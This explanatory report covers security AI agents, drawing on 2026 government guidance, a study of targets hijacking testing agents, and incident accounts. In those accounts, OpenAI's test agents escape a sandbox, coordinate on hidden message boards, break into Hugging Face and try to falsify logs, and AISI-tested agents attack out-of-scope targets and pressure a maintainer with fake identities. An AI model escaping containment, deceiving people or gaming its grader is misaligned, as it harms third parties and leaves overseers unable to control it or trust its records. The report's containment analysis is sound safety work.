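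The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* supports using AI to sort alerts, reconstruct incidents and carry out several planned responses at once. It advises organizations to guard against prompt injection when they feed logs to an AI system, and to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible." It also suggests having AI work out what an intruder could do without triggering an alert. This is useful, but it produces a list of attacks the organization would not detect, so an official should worry about the agent leaking information as well as making wrong firewall changes.

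On July 24, 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice. The agency still expects agents to become a powerful aid to defenders. It repeats the May advice to start with low-risk uses and extend an agent's autonomy gradually. It also recommends red-teaming regularly, checking third-party tools before deployment, and strictly isolating agents from other systems.

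The July advice also covers live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent, which the OpenAI case shows is essential, but it sets no standard for how quickly a person should respond.

### Testing agents that their targets can hijack

A testing agent connects to systems that someone else controls. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the target attacks the agent. They studied 12 popular open-source testing agents and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker controlled only the target and knew nothing about the agent or the person running it. The researchers turned on any optional sandbox or guardrail that an agent offered.

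These tools usually have two main parts. The orchestrator runs the agent loop and enforces any rules about targets. The worker, typically a container on the operator's own machine, runs the commands and connects to the target. The researchers placed misleading material on the target, which led the agents to run the attacker's code in the worker almost every time. The material contained no explicit instructions, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would have had little to detect.

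| What the attacker could do | Tools affected |
|---|---|
| Run code in the worker | 12 of 12 |
| Turn the agent against any target | 12 of 12 |
| Steal secrets, such as the keys that pay for the model | 11 of 12 |
| Keep some control after the worker is reset | 11 of 12 |
| Take over the operator's machine | 10 of 12 |

Some of these attacks depended on outside circumstances, though the researchers judged them likely to work. Three of the ten tools in the last row had no sandbox, so an attacker who hijacked the agent already controlled the machine. In the other seven, the attacker had to escape a sandbox first. STRIX did best, with no reliable way for an attacker to steal its secrets, keep control or reach the operator's machine.

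The researchers blame weak separation between the parts and more privileges than they needed. Seven of the 12 tools had guardrails, but an attacker could still turn all 12 against targets of his choice. Guardrails in the orchestrator check only what the model requests, so they don't stop an attacker who already runs code in the worker and can act without the model.

Pasquini and colleagues propose assuming that the model will behave maliciously and designing the rest of the system to limit what the model and the worker can reach. In practice, the worker would hold no valuable keys, connect only to the agreed targets and run on a machine with nothing else of value on it. These limits protect the operator even if nobody ever solves prompt injection.

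They also argue that a system that stays contained under attack is robust against accidents. That is true of damage outside the scope, but an agent with permission to test the shop's order database could still delete it. The official therefore has to limit methods as well as targets. The study doesn't show how much human approval would help, because the researchers tested the tools without it.

### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

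ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. When OpenAI ran it in the summer of 2026, each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous security work. The agents could install software through a package service inside OpenAI's network, and they used that service to escape the sandbox.

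According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs came well before the break-in. By late May, agents in training had reached the internet through a flaw in the package service and were leaving messages there for one another. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

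A week later, the agents' activity disabled the package service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and let security tests resume on July 7. Agents started another message board the next day, and by the night of July 9 an agent had found a new way past the network controls.

The agents were looking for answers to the test, and they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. They used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online and flaws in the company's own systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

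Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On July 19, another internal alert led OpenAI's staff to connect the break-in to their tests. They told Hugging Face and stopped the tests on July 20.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, analyzed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the May and June warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

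Difficult tasks played a large part. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A testing agent needs a rule for when to give up, and its developer should not reward it for persisting regardless of the consequences.

Some agents also tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not detect the cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the record of tool calls that its graders and monitors used. An official should store any security agent's logs where the agent cannot write to them.

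### AISI's tests with live internet and in simulation

Later that month, agents went beyond their authorized scope in the exercise where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, again with the developers' classifiers switched off. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are a rough guide to how often such actions would recur, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

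In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

The agents had been acting outside their scope since July 25, but the first alert came on July 28, when general security monitoring happened to flag unusual traffic. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran. AISI's staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

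A mistake in the instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve within the scope. This explains only part of the behavior, because agents also left the scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising," given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers. He is right that the setup made attacks on real targets possible, but the result is still worrying because nobody had told the agent to deceive people.

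Other models also go outside their assigned scope. AISI sets a scope and rules for every hacking task, and it counts a model as cheating if it breaks them to reach the goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 12.6% of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. A pre-release version of Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Nobody had asked for the attacks, the targets were out of scope, and OpenAI's classifiers were off.

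Astra had about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, but it may still be the more dangerous of the two for security testing.

Explicit instructions help considerably. In AISI's other simulations, Astra nearly stopped attacking out-of-scope targets once the instructions ruled out using the internet. But at the remaining rate of 2 in 500 runs, an agent that runs 1,000 tests a year would still attack the wrong target about four times.

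### What this means for ordinary use

The official at the shop shouldn't treat 29.2% as a forecast. The tests at OpenAI and AISI used hard hacking tasks and ran without the classifiers that ordinary customers get. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models would compromise systems outside the scope of ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

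These results are encouraging, but they come from the company whose models caused the incident, and they don't cover customers who run the model in other software. A security firm may want the classifiers off, because a filter that blocks hacking also blocks the firm's legitimate work. Its testing agent would then run under conditions much closer to AISI's than to an ordinary customer's.

Classifiers that detect hacking may catch few of a defensive agent's mistakes, because closing an alert or changing a firewall rule is part of its normal work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorized actions as separate dangers and wants safeguards against both, and an official authorizing such an agent should do the same.

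### Terms for a security agent

The incidents suggest the following terms.

| Term | Defensive agent | Testing agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | A written list of the machines and firewall rules it may change | A written list of systems whose owners have agreed, which the network enforces by blocking everything else |
| **Methods** | Only actions that the official has approved in advance | No deleting data, deceiving people or publishing software |
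| **Logs and monitoring** | It can read logs but not delete them, and cannot disable a detection rule | It sends logs to a system that it cannot change |
| **Stopping** | An employee on call can revoke its credentials | Someone watches the run, and software halts it at the first attempt to leave the scope |
| **Giving up** | It passes unclear cases to a person | It stops after a set time and reports that it failed |
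| **Notice** | It tells a machine's owner as soon as it isolates the machine | The operator tells anyone affected outside the scope the same day |

Network controls have to restrict a testing agent to its permitted targets, because written instructions are not enough. AISI's instructions listed permitted and forbidden targets, but the agents had open internet access and could still reach systems outside the test.

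Blocking an agent's direct connections is not enough. OpenAI had blocked them, but its agents got out through a shared service. A testing agent is also unusually good at defeating such barriers because its task is to find flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. The operator therefore needs several independent barriers and should test them before the first run, including any service that the agent's machine shares with others.

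A person who can stop the agent also needs a clear rule for when to do so. OpenAI's staff looked into the June 27 alert and let the run continue. Stopping a test usually wastes little more than computing time, while letting it continue could harm another company. The authorization should therefore require staff to stop the run first and to give a written reason before restarting it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run.

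Quick notice lets the people affected change their credentials and look for damage. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it a week after the break-in ended. AISI told OpenAI what its models had done on August 3, six days after discovering the problem, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify users. The operator should collect the necessary contacts before the test, including those at the companies that host the targets.

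### When waiting for approval helps the attacker

Requiring a person to approve every decision to isolate a machine can give an intruder time to spread. If the first alert at Hugging Face had come at 8 p.m. and an employee had dealt with it at 9 the next morning, the intruding agents could already have had administrative access to several clusters. Isolating a healthy machine by mistake might have done much less harm than that delay.

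Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is genuine, $D$ the extra damage an intruder does while the agent waits for approval, and $W$ the cost of wrongly isolating a machine until someone releases it. Isolating the machine at once is the cheaper choice on average when

$$p > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

Suppose isolating a machine by mistake would cost the shop $1,000 in lost orders overnight, while an intruder left alone until morning would do $20,000 of damage. The agent should then isolate the machine if the chance of an intrusion is above about 4.8%, or 1 in 21.

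A manager who responds faster doesn't necessarily change the threshold for isolating a machine. If she answers within 15 minutes, an intruder has less time to do damage, but she can also release a healthy machine sooner. The threshold stays the same if the damage from an intrusion and the disruption from isolating a healthy machine both grow steadily with time. It is therefore usually better for the agent to isolate the machine, call her immediately and let her reverse the decision. The exception is a machine whose sudden loss does immediate harm, such as one that controls medical equipment.

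The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person approve high-impact or state-changing actions before an agent takes them, but it allows autonomous actions that are reversible and approved in advance. Isolating a machine is both state-changing and reversible, so it could fall under either rule. The official can settle this by approving certain isolations in the deployment authorization.

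The argument has a weakness, because an attacker can influence $p$. If he knows the agent isolates machines quickly, he can fake signs of a break-in to make it take the shop offline. The official should therefore limit how many machines the agent can isolate at once, and require a person's approval for the payment server and the machine that stores the logs. With a limit of three machines at $1,000 each, a false alarm would cost at most $3,000 a night.

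The need for speed does not justify letting an agent close important alerts, delete logs or open the firewall by itself. An alert left open overnight takes an analyst a few minutes to handle in the morning, while closing the wrong one could hide the whole attack. An agent can therefore restrict access quickly, but a person should decide when to restore access or reduce monitoring.

The model can also cause delays. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack, they ran into the guardrails of US models and switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Axios. A company that relies on a defensive agent should test it on real attack material beforehand and have another way to respond if the model refuses.
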